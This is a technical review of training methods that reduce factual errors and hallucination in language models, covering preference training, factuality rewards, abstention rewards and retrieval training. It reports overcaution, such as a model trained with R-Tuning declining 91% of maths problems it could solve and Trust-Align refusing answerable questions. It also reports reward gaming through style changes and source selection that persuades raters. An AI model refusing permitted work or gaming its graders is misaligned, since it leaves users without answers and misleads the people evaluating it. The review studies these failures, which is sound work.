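These are the average numbers of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2 7B, on people and medical conditions that were not in the training data:

| Training | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medicine: right | Medicine: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
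| Example answers only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, pairs from Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, pairs from the model's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

With the Wikipedia checks, the model made fewer wrong claims and more right ones. The checker that built the pairs also graded the results, so the researchers had people check some answers from Llama 1. Accuracy on biographies rose from 58% to 85% by the human count. The automatic grader's figures were higher, at 67% and 92%, but the gain was similar.

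The confidence method is attractive where no good reference text exists, but it was less reliable. On medical questions, Llama 1's wrong claims rose from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer. The method can also reinforce outdated answers. If a model names the former office-holder 20 times out of 20, that answer gets a perfect confidence score, and training makes it even more likely.

### Marking individual sentences

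A chosen answer is rarely all true, but ordinary DPO rewards its false sentences along with its true ones. It also penalises the true sentences in the rejected answer. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a separate model, ANAH-v2, to mark each sentence as true or false. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its sentences, so the method leaves out the false sentences of the chosen answer and the true sentences of the rejected one.

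They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 others about different topics. As graded by ANAH-v2, which had also produced the training labels, the share of true sentences was 49.2% before training, 68.4% after ordinary DPO with the same labels, and 77.5% with the marking. The corresponding scores on FactScore, the Wikipedia-based checker that Tian and colleagues used, were 19.4%, 23.4% and 25.6%. The methods rank in the same order on both, but the gain from training with the marking was 28 points on ANAH-v2 and 6 on FactScore. The levels aren't comparable, because FactScore counts single claims and ANAH-v2 counts whole sentences, but the ANAH-v2 result still probably overstates the improvement.

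Whole-answer labels are adequate for questions with one-word answers, such as who held an office in a given year. Marking individual sentences matters for biographies, histories and reports, where a wrong date can appear among correct ones.

### Facts the model has not learned

All these methods work best when the model has some basis for the chosen answer. Without one, it can't work out the answer from the question, and it may partly learn to state specific names or dates it hasn't stored. Liu and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues' *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) as evidence that fine-tuning on little-known facts can encourage hallucination.

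An experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests how this happens in preference training. They gave the model a reference document when it wrote the chosen answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. This should have improved the chosen answers, but the model's share of true sentences fell from 49.2% to 39.4% after training. Gu and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between the prompts caused the drop, and note that Lin and colleagues saw the same effect in *FLAME* (2024), another study of factual training.

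Across the test questions, the number of true sentences rose from 461 to 877, but the number of false ones rose from 476 to 1,347. These counts suggest that the model had learned to write the long, detailed answers that a document makes possible, and then had to write them without the document.

The same problem could affect pairs made by correcting a model's answers. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) has a model check and rewrite its answer one sentence at a time, then uses the corrected version as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. These pairs show exactly what was wrong. But if the corrections come from a web search, as they can in *EVER*, the chosen answer may contain facts the model has never learned.

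It is safer to sample both answers in a pair from the model itself, with the same prompt, and to select facts that it gets right only some of the time. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked a model many times whether a statement was true. They discarded facts that it always got right, since there was little to improve, and those that it always got wrong, since it probably hadn't learned them. They then paired the model's right and wrong answers for each remaining fact.

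Training can add new facts to a model's weights, as the *PretrainRL* results show, but it can also badly damage the model's other abilities. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning cut Qwen3 4B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 84% to under 1%. Their combined loss avoided most of this damage, with a GSM8K score of 81%, though the model's score on a test of varied reasoning tasks fell from 72% to 66%. Retrieval is usually the better choice for a fact that will change again next year.

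### Rewarding accuracy directly

Preference pairs usually come from answers the model gave before training, so they go out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning instead scores new answers throughout training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary reward. For each answer, the software retrieves passages from web pages collected beforehand, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, checks whether the answer contradicts them. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any.

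The training algorithm samples several answers to a prompt and weights each one by subtracting the average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if two of eight answers receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two accurate answers then get a weight of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6, so training makes accurate answers more likely and inaccurate ones less likely. If all eight answers are false, every reward equals the average and the prompt provides no training signal about accuracy. The method can therefore only reinforce accurate answers that the model already gives sometimes. An answer of "I don't know" also receives a 1 because it contradicts nothing, so some of the drop in errors comes from abstention.

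On Qwen3 8B, the all-or-nothing reward reduced the share of false claims in long answers by roughly 40%, compared with about 12% for DPO on factual pairs and about 32% for a reward based on the percentage of correct claims. Only the relative changes are safe to quote, because the paper gives the untrained model's error rate as 76.2% in one place and 61.9% in another. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the percentage-based reward lowered the score by 22.8% and the all-or-nothing reward by only 1.4%. Chen and colleagues argue that the percentage-based reward gives partial credit for changes in style that happen to raise the checker's score, and that the all-or-nothing reward is less prone to this.

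Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found a much larger loss of content with a similar reward. On Qwen3 4B, the reward raised the share of answers with no unsupported sentence from 21% to 41%, but coverage of the points that a good answer should include fell from 46% to 33%. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, long answers kept nearly as many correct claims as before.

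Differences in design may explain this. Wang and colleagues gave no reward to an answer if the evidence failed to support any one of its sentences, whereas Chen and colleagues penalised only contradictions. Under the stricter rule, the model loses its whole reward for a true statement that the documents don't mention, so the safest policy is to write less. The weakness of the looser rule is that a false statement goes unpunished if no document contradicts it. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any of their tests of general ability fell by more than 10%, which would have limited the loss of ability.

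As a remedy, Wang and colleagues based half of the reward on factual support, 40% on a checklist of points for each question, and 10% on a comparison with the untrained model's answer. This improved both measures over the untrained model, to 27% and 50%, but lost most of the gain in factual support. No version of the reward helped much with biographies written from memory. The share with no unsupported sentences stayed near zero, which the researchers attributed to how little information the model had about the people.

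Other designs give the model more information about what it did wrong. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes rewards for individual reasoning steps, rewards for individual statements, and a three-way reward that distinguishes correct answers, false answers and expressions of uncertainty. The all-or-nothing reward is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Only Say What You Know* (2026).

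### Whether the improvement carries over

Nobody can build pairs for every question users might ask, so the value of the training depends on how well it carries over. Yuan and colleagues trained two Llama models only on biographies of famous people, using FactScore to choose the better answer, and then tested them on other tasks. They tried DPO and four related algorithms. These are the DPO results, as percentages of right claims for the first two tasks and right answers for the others:

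| Test | Llama 2 7B: before | After | Llama 3 8B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of other people | 82.1 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 91.9 |
| Long answers on varied topics | 60.4 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| Questions with a false premise | 23.0 | 36.2 | 82.9 | 56.0 |
| Short factual questions | 68.1 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 70.2 |

Accuracy on short factual questions fell with all five algorithms on both models. On questions with false premises, Llama 2 improved, but Llama 3 lost 27 points, becoming far more likely to accept the mistaken assumption. Both models improved on biographies, so a developer who tested only biographies would have missed these declines.

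Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training was too superficial to affect other tasks, because it changed less than a third as many of Llama 2's word choices on the varied topics as on biographies. That fits the small gains in long answers but not a 27-point fall, which must reflect a real change in behaviour. Adding their pairs about single facts raised Llama 3's false-premise score to 67.3% and its short-answer score to 77.3%, but its average over all four tests was still 76.2%, compared with 78.2% for the untrained model. The pairs worked better with some of the other algorithms.

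The *Mask-DPO* results are more encouraging. Gu and colleagues' training questions covered 2,682 topics and included no biographies, yet the share of correct claims in Llama 3.1 8B's biographies rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Tian and colleagues' method raised the same model's share to 38.0%, so sentence marking can't be the main reason the training carried over to biographies. The range of topics may matter more. With about 2,700 training questions in each case, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0% on their main test, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. Training also helped more when the model represented the training topics as similar to those in the test.

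The two studies are compatible. Yuan and colleagues' pairs covered one kind of question, and adding more of them made short answers worse. Gu and colleagues tested only whether the training carried over to another form of long answer, not to short questions or false premises. Their training also made biographies shorter as well as more accurate. Wrong claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but right ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

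Gu and colleagues go further and argue that training changed the model's knowledge, not just which answers it favours. They sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the best. They reason that if the untrained model had the same knowledge, its best answer should catch up as the number of samples grows. It trailed by 23 points with one sample and still trailed by 13 with 256. The remaining gap could also come from a change in style, because a short, cautious answer is more likely to have no false sentences.

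### Preference pairs built on dates

There is little direct evidence on whether preference training reduces temporal errors. None of the preference-training experiments described above used pairs built from dated facts, and Chaduvula and colleagues state that their definition of hallucination doesn't specifically cover temporal correctness. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao and colleagues moved a model's default answers towards a chosen year, but they used no rejected answers. Their result therefore doesn't show whether preference pairs would work better or would teach a model to use the year in a question.

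*KuaFu* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about long records of what a user did online. The reward penalises putting an event at the wrong time, as well as invention, omission and faulty reasoning. On 1,000 test questions, fully correct answers rose from 56% to 90%, and answers with invented content fell from 33.5% to 4.5%. Most other errors fell similarly. But the model was given a compressed version of the records, so the result concerns reading dates from supplied data rather than recalling them.

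The methods above would need some changes to handle dated facts. A checker that compares answers with today's Wikipedia may mark a correct answer about 2015 as false, or accept the current office-holder as the answer to a question about the past. The contradiction check in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* has a related problem, because an answer that was right for its year may contradict a newer page. The checker needs the date each question refers to and records of when each fact held.

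The pairs themselves should come in mirrored form, so that each answer is right for one date and wrong for another:

| Question | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| As of October 2019, which team does Tom Brady play for? | New England Patriots | Tampa Bay Buccaneers |
| As of October 2020, which team does Tom Brady play for? | Tampa Bay Buccaneers | New England Patriots |

If trained on only the second pair, the model could reduce its loss by favouring the Buccaneers whatever the year, which would replace an outdated answer with an anachronism in questions about 2019. Training on both pairs prevents this shortcut from working. If β is 0.1 and the model favours the Buccaneers by a gap of 10 in both questions, the loss is 0.313 on the second pair but 1.313 on the first. The average is 0.813, higher than the initial 0.693. The model can lower the loss on both pairs only by responding to the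 date.

Undated questions about the present are riskier to train on than dated ones. A preference pair that teaches the current coach's name becomes wrong when the club appoints someone else, and by then training has made the model more likely to give the old name. Including the date in the prompt keeps the pair correct.

Mirrored pairs may also be prone to displacement, because the two answers are similar and each is rejected half the time. Both names could lose probability to a third. A next-word loss on the chosen answers should help, as it did in *PretrainRL*, but no experiment reported here tests it on such pairs.

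## Telling better knowledge from more refusals

A model can make fewer errors after training without having learned anything. Some of its wrong answers may have become right, but others may have become abstentions or answers too vague to be wrong, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". In long answers, the model can also make fewer claims. The biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiment lost about half their wrong claims, but also about a quarter of their right ones.

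Vague answers are harder to detect than refusals. In the experiment by Chaduvula and colleagues, Qwen3 8B had the largest drop in errors of the seven models, but it also became slightly less helpful. Either vaguer answers or more frequent refusals could explain both changes.

### Counting right, wrong and withheld answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, sort answers into four groups: right, partly right, wrong and withheld. For example, if a question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place and the reference answer is 24.8, then "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. With $c$ right answers, $p$ partly right, $i$ wrong and $a$ withheld, out of $N$ questions, the main measures are:

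$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{N} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{c+p+i}{N}$$

$$\text{accuracy when attempting} = \frac{c}{c+p+i} \qquad \text{wrong share of non-correct responses} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind the benchmark, calls the last measure the hallucination rate. Other researchers use that name for wrong answers as a share of all questions, so two published rates may not be comparable.

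Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 questions before and after training (all figures are invented, and no answer is partly right).

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 560 |
| Wrong | 300 | 100 |
| Withheld | 100 | 340 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 56% |
| Coverage | 90% | 66% |
| Accuracy when attempting | 67% | 85% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | 75% | 23% |

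The last two measures improve a lot, although the model now gives 40 fewer right answers. The model may have learned nothing and started withholding 40 answers it used to get right and 200 it used to get wrong. But the totals would also fit a model that has learned 50 new facts and now withholds 90 answers it used to get right.

The share of non-correct responses that are wrong rather than withheld can get worse when a model learns more. If the original model learned the answers to the 100 questions it had declined to answer, and nothing else changed, it would have 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones. The wrong share would rise from 75% to 100%, although the number of errors would stay the same.

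For facts that change over time, it helps to count those that changed before the training cutoff separately from those that changed after it. Developers usually want new abstentions on the later changes, because the model's training data can't include them, but new abstentions on the earlier ones may be replacing correct answers.

### Making both versions answer

The most direct test of whether the model has learned anything is to tell both versions to answer every question, guessing if necessary. Suppose the original version gets 20 of the 100 questions it had declined to answer right, for a total of 620 correct answers. If the trained version gets 60 of its 340 right, its total is also 620, and training has probably changed only when the model answers. A total of 680 would be evidence that the model had gained knowledge, and 580 that it had lost some.

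Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, made this comparison between two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
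| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini made about a quarter as many errors as o4-mini. When both had to guess, they scored almost the same, so nearly all of the difference in errors came from how willing each model was to answer. GPT-5-mini tended to abstain on questions it was more likely to get wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it attempted with the ordinary prompt, but on only about 9% of the extra ones it attempted when told to guess (assuming its other answers stayed the same).

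Forcing a model to answer shows only what it produces under that instruction. A model trained heavily to decline may keep declining or guess carelessly, so it is worth trying several wordings of the instruction.

To test whether the model has become better at choosing which questions to answer, which forced answers alone don't show, the tester can compare the two versions at equal coverage. This requires a confidence score for each answer, such as how often the model repeats it when asked ten times. In the invented example, the trained version attempted 660 questions and got 560 right, so the tester takes the original version's 660 most confident answers out of the 900 it gave. If the confidence score is unrelated to accuracy, about 440 of them will be right. If 560 are right, the developer could have matched the trained version's result without training by withholding the original model's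 least confident answers. If only 500 are right, training has improved something, and the forced answers help to show whether it was the model's knowledge or its choice of questions.

Kalai and colleagues' experiments show how much a developer can reduce wrong answers without retraining a model. They asked four leading models each question twice, had each model judge whether its own two answers agreed, and withheld the answer if they didn't. Wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of questions for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. Right answers also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 37% to 34% for Claude. The models' weights did not change, so the drop in wrong answers did not come from learning. Training that reduces errors no further than this check does offers little benefit beyond lower running costs.

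### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

A year earlier, the same four researchers, three of them then at OpenAI, had set out a theory of why models guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

They argue that such errors begin in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. For a simplified setting, they prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, here meaning roughly that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they occur.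 Later training can break the link between that share and the error rate by teaching the model to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that later training doesn't fully remove these errors because of how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than an answer with factual errors. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by such scores, so they tend to select models that guess.

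The usual remedy is a penalty for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −$L$. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, answering pays when

$$q - (1-q)L > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With no penalty, it always pays to guess. With a penalty of 1, answering pays above 50% confidence, with a penalty of 3 above 75%, and with a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 paper pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

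With the same scoring, the original version in the invented example scores 600 − 300$L$ and the trained version scores 560 − 100$L$, so the trained version is better whenever $L$ is above 0.2. Even if the model has learned no new facts, training has made it more useful to anyone for whom a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in each question, so that a model can guess when there is none and abstain when it is high. In their experiment with four models, a check that withheld inconsistent answers lowered every model's accuracy under ordinary scoring, which would discourage a developer from adopting it. When the penalty was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, although at a penalty of zero it picked the better of the two answers and never withheld one.

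The theory shows that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, but that is only indirect evidence that the tests cause models to guess. A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. When the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models still guessed so often that, without the consistency check, they scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

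Neither a penalty nor the consistency check will stop an outdated answer that the model repeats with high confidence.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident an answer should be, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and withheld ignores hedged answers and how much harm different errors do. They don't expect search to solve the problem, because ordinary scoring still rewards guessing when search finds no clear answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

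### Rewarding abstention in training

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty of this kind to training. The reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. As in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the algorithm favours sampled answers whose reward is above average. If the reward were +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, a group containing only errors and abstentions would give no training signal, because every answer would have the same reward. With the three-value reward, the abstentions in that group are above average and become more likely.

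If the group also contains right answers, the algorithm favours abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones, because the average is then below 0, and discourages it when right answers are in the majority. This is the 50% threshold from the formula above, applied to the model's own samples.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions and tested it on that benchmark and three others, with and without retrieved documents. These are the averages, as percentages of questions:

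| Training | No documents: right | Wrong | Withheld | Documents: right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0 |
| Two-value reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-value reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Without documents, the three-value reward cut errors by more than half, but right answers fell slightly, so the whole improvement came from abstaining. The two-value reward raised right answers by 4.6 points, but it also made the model attempt the 14.8% of questions it had previously declined to answer. Getting just under a third of those right would explain the entire gain, so the gain isn't evidence of new knowledge.

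With documents, training with the two-value reward raised right answers by 14.5 points. The untrained model had declined to answer only 8.2% of questions, so attempting those could account for at most 8.2 points of the gain, and the model must also have become better at using the documents. Training with the three-value reward also produced more right answers than no training, even though the model declined to answer far more questions.

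Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If the reward is $r$, answering pays when $q$ is above $(1+r)/2$. The results on their main benchmark, with documents, moved as the formula predicts:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

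They prefer a reward of 0 because it gives the largest difference between the numbers of right and wrong answers. But one error cancels one right answer in that measure, and the reward of 0 was set up the same way, so the result partly follows from this choice. If an error does a user more harm than about 1.7 right answers do good, the reward of +0.5 is better for that user.

### Training that refuses too much

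Teaching a model to abstain can make it withhold answers it could have given. One method, R-Tuning, fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it seems unable to answer. In Wei and colleagues' version, these were the questions the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. They then tested the trained model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems unrelated to the training questions. The model had solved 83% of the problems before training, but afterwards it declined 91% and solved 2.4%.

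The share of its non-correct responses that were wrong answers rather than refusals fell from 96% to 7%, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have seen a great success. The model trained with the three-value reward solved 85% of the problems and declined 3%.

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, found a milder form of the problem in LLaVA 1.5 7B, an older model that answers questions about images. They counted a question as known if the model got it right in at least 7 of 10 attempts, which left 40% of the questions unknown. Their main measure, the "truthful rate", adds right answers and refusals of unknown questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on right answers to known questions and refusals of unknown ones raised the truthful rate from 47.6% to 67.1%, but the share of right answers fell from 45.8% to 34.4%.

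They also tried preference pairs that favoured the right answer over a refusal on known questions, and a refusal over a wrong answer on unknown ones. With DPO, right answers rose to 51.9%, but refusals of unknown questions made up only 5.5% of all cases. ORPO, a related method that includes the ordinary next-word loss, kept right answers at 45.9% and raised those refusals to 14.1%. Both methods preserved more right answers than ordinary fine-tuning but produced fewer refusals of unknown questions.

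### How much leading models guess

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models have no search tool or documents, and the prompt tells them to answer only if confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that declined every question would score 0 and would have placed fourth among the 36 models tested for the 2025 paper.

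By autumn 2026 the scores were much higher, but leading models still differed widely in how often they guessed. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon had the top net score, 54, and gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it did not get right. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. That is about 69% of the questions it did not get right, roughly six times Carbon's share.

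By the formula above, Fable 5.1 is the better model if the penalty for an error is less than about half the value of a right answer, and Carbon is better if the penalty is larger.

Gemini 4 Argon guessed least, with a wrong share of 4%, but a low wrong share is not evidence of knowledge. Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest share, 1%, on an earlier version of the leaderboard.

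A higher net score can come from more knowledge or less guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's score had risen sharply, mainly because its wrong share had fallen from 92% to 51%, while its accuracy rose only modestly. Gemini 3 Pro's lead in late 2025 came from higher accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains that the model was 14 points more accurate than the next most accurate model but still guessed often.

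The differences between models weaken the strongest form of Kalai and colleagues' theory. Developers compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet some have released models that guess far less than others, so ordinary scoring can't be the only influence. Some of the variation may come from differences in how models respond to the prompt, which states that abstaining is better than a wrong answer but not by how much. Users who give no such instruction may see different rates of guessing.

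### Whether abstention conceals the error

There is a good case that abstention conceals errors. The right fact is still missing from the model's weights, or the model still ranks the wrong one higher, so the error can return when conditions change. GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose from 21% to 77% of questions when the prompt told it to guess. A user who insists on an answer, or software that requires a name in every field, could have the same effect.

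However, when a model lacks an answer and responds "I don't know", the user can look elsewhere and the software can run a search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but few wrong guesses may therefore suit systems with search tools. If a club appointed its coach after the training cutoff, an abstention is the most accurate answer the model can give without documents. An answer such as "as of early 2025, the coach was ..." would often be more useful, provided the name and the date are right.

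The stronger argument depends on what the model would have answered if it had not abstained. If most of the withheld answers are wrong when a tester forces the model to give them, as GPT-5-mini's were, the abstentions reflect fairly well what the model knows. If most are right, "I don't know" is false, and training has suppressed correct answers along with errors. This probably happened with the model that declined 91% of the maths problems, since it had previously been able to solve most of them. Even an accurate abstention leaves the user without the fact, so a developer should record that the question went unanswered as well as that an error was avoided.

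## Training a model to use the documents it retrieves

A model with a search tool can look up a fact it doesn't know instead of abstaining. This works only if the model searches when it needs to, evaluates what it finds, and cites passages that support its answer. Developers can train a model to do all three, since these skills concern how it responds to documents rather than which facts it has stored, but training one skill can make another worse.

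### Rating answers by their sources

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, open links, scroll and save quotations, which it then used to write an answer. It learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. Raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train a reward model. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

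Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters preferred the system's answers to answers by the people it had learned to imitate 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Much of the gain came from the reward model, since raters preferred the answer it scored highest out of 64 to a single answer from the same system 68% of the time.

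Sources made this kind of rating practical because raters could judge whether a reliable source in the answer, or common knowledge, supported each claim instead of researching it themselves. Even so, a comparison took about ten minutes, and raters agreed with the researchers only 74% of the time.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described a similar DeepMind system called GopherCite. It sent the user's question to Google and answered with a quotation, which the software forced to match the source word for word. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to support it, and the reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs. A fine-tuned model's first answer passed both tests on 50% of 115 factual questions. The pass rate was 80% when the reward model chose the best of 64 answers.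 When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest reward scores, the pass rate on the rest rose to 90%.

An answer can be supported by a quotation and still be false. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, raters judged 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative when compared with reference answers. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

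GopherCite's raters also couldn't see what the model had left out, because they saw the quotation but not the other search results. The reward model had the same limitation. Nakano and colleagues warn that their own procedure gives models an incentive to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. This matters especially for facts that change. An old page that lists a club's former coach as the current one fully supports that answer, and a rater who hasn't heard about the change has no reason to mark it down.

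For the comparison with Reddit, Nakano and colleagues told raters to accept any answer that had been accurate at some point in the previous ten years. Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all acceptable answers to a question about the current US president. The rule was fair to old Reddit posts, and the researchers did not use it in training, but it meant the 69% figure could not reflect whether answers were outdated.

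### Following a document against memory

Retrieval can't correct an outdated memory if the model ignores the document. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) taught models to follow documents by training them on deliberately false ones. They took facts about well-known subjects from Wikidata, had GPT-4 write passages containing them, and replaced the key names. In one example, the altered passages described the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as president of the United States. For a question about the head of state of Moore's country, the chosen answer was Komšić, and the rejected answer was Charles III, which is correct in reality.

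All the training pairs had this form, with the false document's answer chosen and the true answer rejected. The table shows how often four models followed the altered passage on questions about a single fact. The second column shows the untrained model's results with the stronger of two prompts that told it to rely on the passage.

| Model | Untrained | Prompt only | Fine-tuning on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
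|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

The rejected answers were essential, since fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone changed almost nothing. Prompting made Llama 3 slightly worse, though it takes less work than training and is worth trying first.

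These scores don't measure good judgement, because an answer failed if it mentioned the true fact. A model that gave the name in the passage and then warned that it was wrong would have lost the point, even though that would be the best answer for most users. The scoring may partly explain why the untrained GPT-4o followed the passage only 12% of the time, far less than the models in *ClashEval*. The false facts were also about famous subjects, which makes them easier to recognise as false.

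Bi and colleagues recommend this training as a standard step, partly because it changed TruthfulQA scores by at most about two percentage points. The models answered those questions without documents, so the scores show that the training did little damage to parametric memory, but not how readily the trained models accept a bad document. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the method extensively in ordinary retrieval systems.

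### Refusing and citing

Following a document doesn't help if the document lacks the answer. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, trained models to refuse in such cases and to cite correctly in others. Their method, Trust-Align, uses 19,000 preference pairs. The chosen response in each pair answers with citations if the documents support an answer and refuses if they don't. The rejected responses are mistakes made by a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, of five kinds: wrong answers, answers that should have been refusals, needless refusals, superfluous citations, and citations that don't support the claim.

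The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on three question sets. FRONT is an earlier method of training models to cite. The answer score measures how well the responses cover the reference claims found in the documents, the refusal score measures how well the model both answers and refuses at the right times, and the citation score measures whether citations support the claims. All three scores run from 0 to 100.

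| Question set and training | Questions answered | Answer score | Refusal score | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (64% answerable): FRONT | 99% | 62 | 42 | 66 |
| ASQA: chosen responses only | 69% | 52 | 66 | 81 |
| ASQA: Trust-Align | 56% | 54 | 65 | 88 |
| QAMPARI (30% answerable): FRONT | 100% | 14 | 23 | 20 |
| QAMPARI: chosen responses only | 24% | 34 | 71 | 48 |
| QAMPARI: Trust-Align | 22% | 35 | 71 | 59 |
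| ELI5 (21% answerable): FRONT | 100% | 19 | 18 | 45 |
| ELI5: chosen responses only | 24% | 23 | 65 | 47 |
| ELI5: Trust-Align | 16% | 21 | 64 | 50 |

Here, unlike in *Context-DPO*, fine-tuning on the chosen responses produced nearly all the improvement in refusals. DPO mainly improved the citations, so a developer who cares only about refusals may not need it.

Trust-Align also made the model somewhat too cautious. On all three sets, it answered fewer questions than the documents could support. The effect was much stronger for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B on ExpertQA, which the training data did not cover. That model answered only 7% of the questions, although the published scores imply that about 31% were answerable. When the researchers removed the unanswerable questions from the training data, two Llama models instead answered every question on ASQA.

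In this scheme, an answer from memory counts as an error even if it is true. The model should refuse unless the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. This rule suits a tool that searches a company's contracts, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that in many other applications the model is expected to use its own knowledge too.

The insufficient documents in Trust-Align are on a similar subject but don't contain the answer. A page that gives an answer for the wrong year is harder to reject. *NeoQA* (2025) tested models on invented news events, so they could not answer from memory, and found that the models struggled with subtle mismatches between question and evidence. Refusal training for temporal questions should therefore include pages that are relevant but too old.

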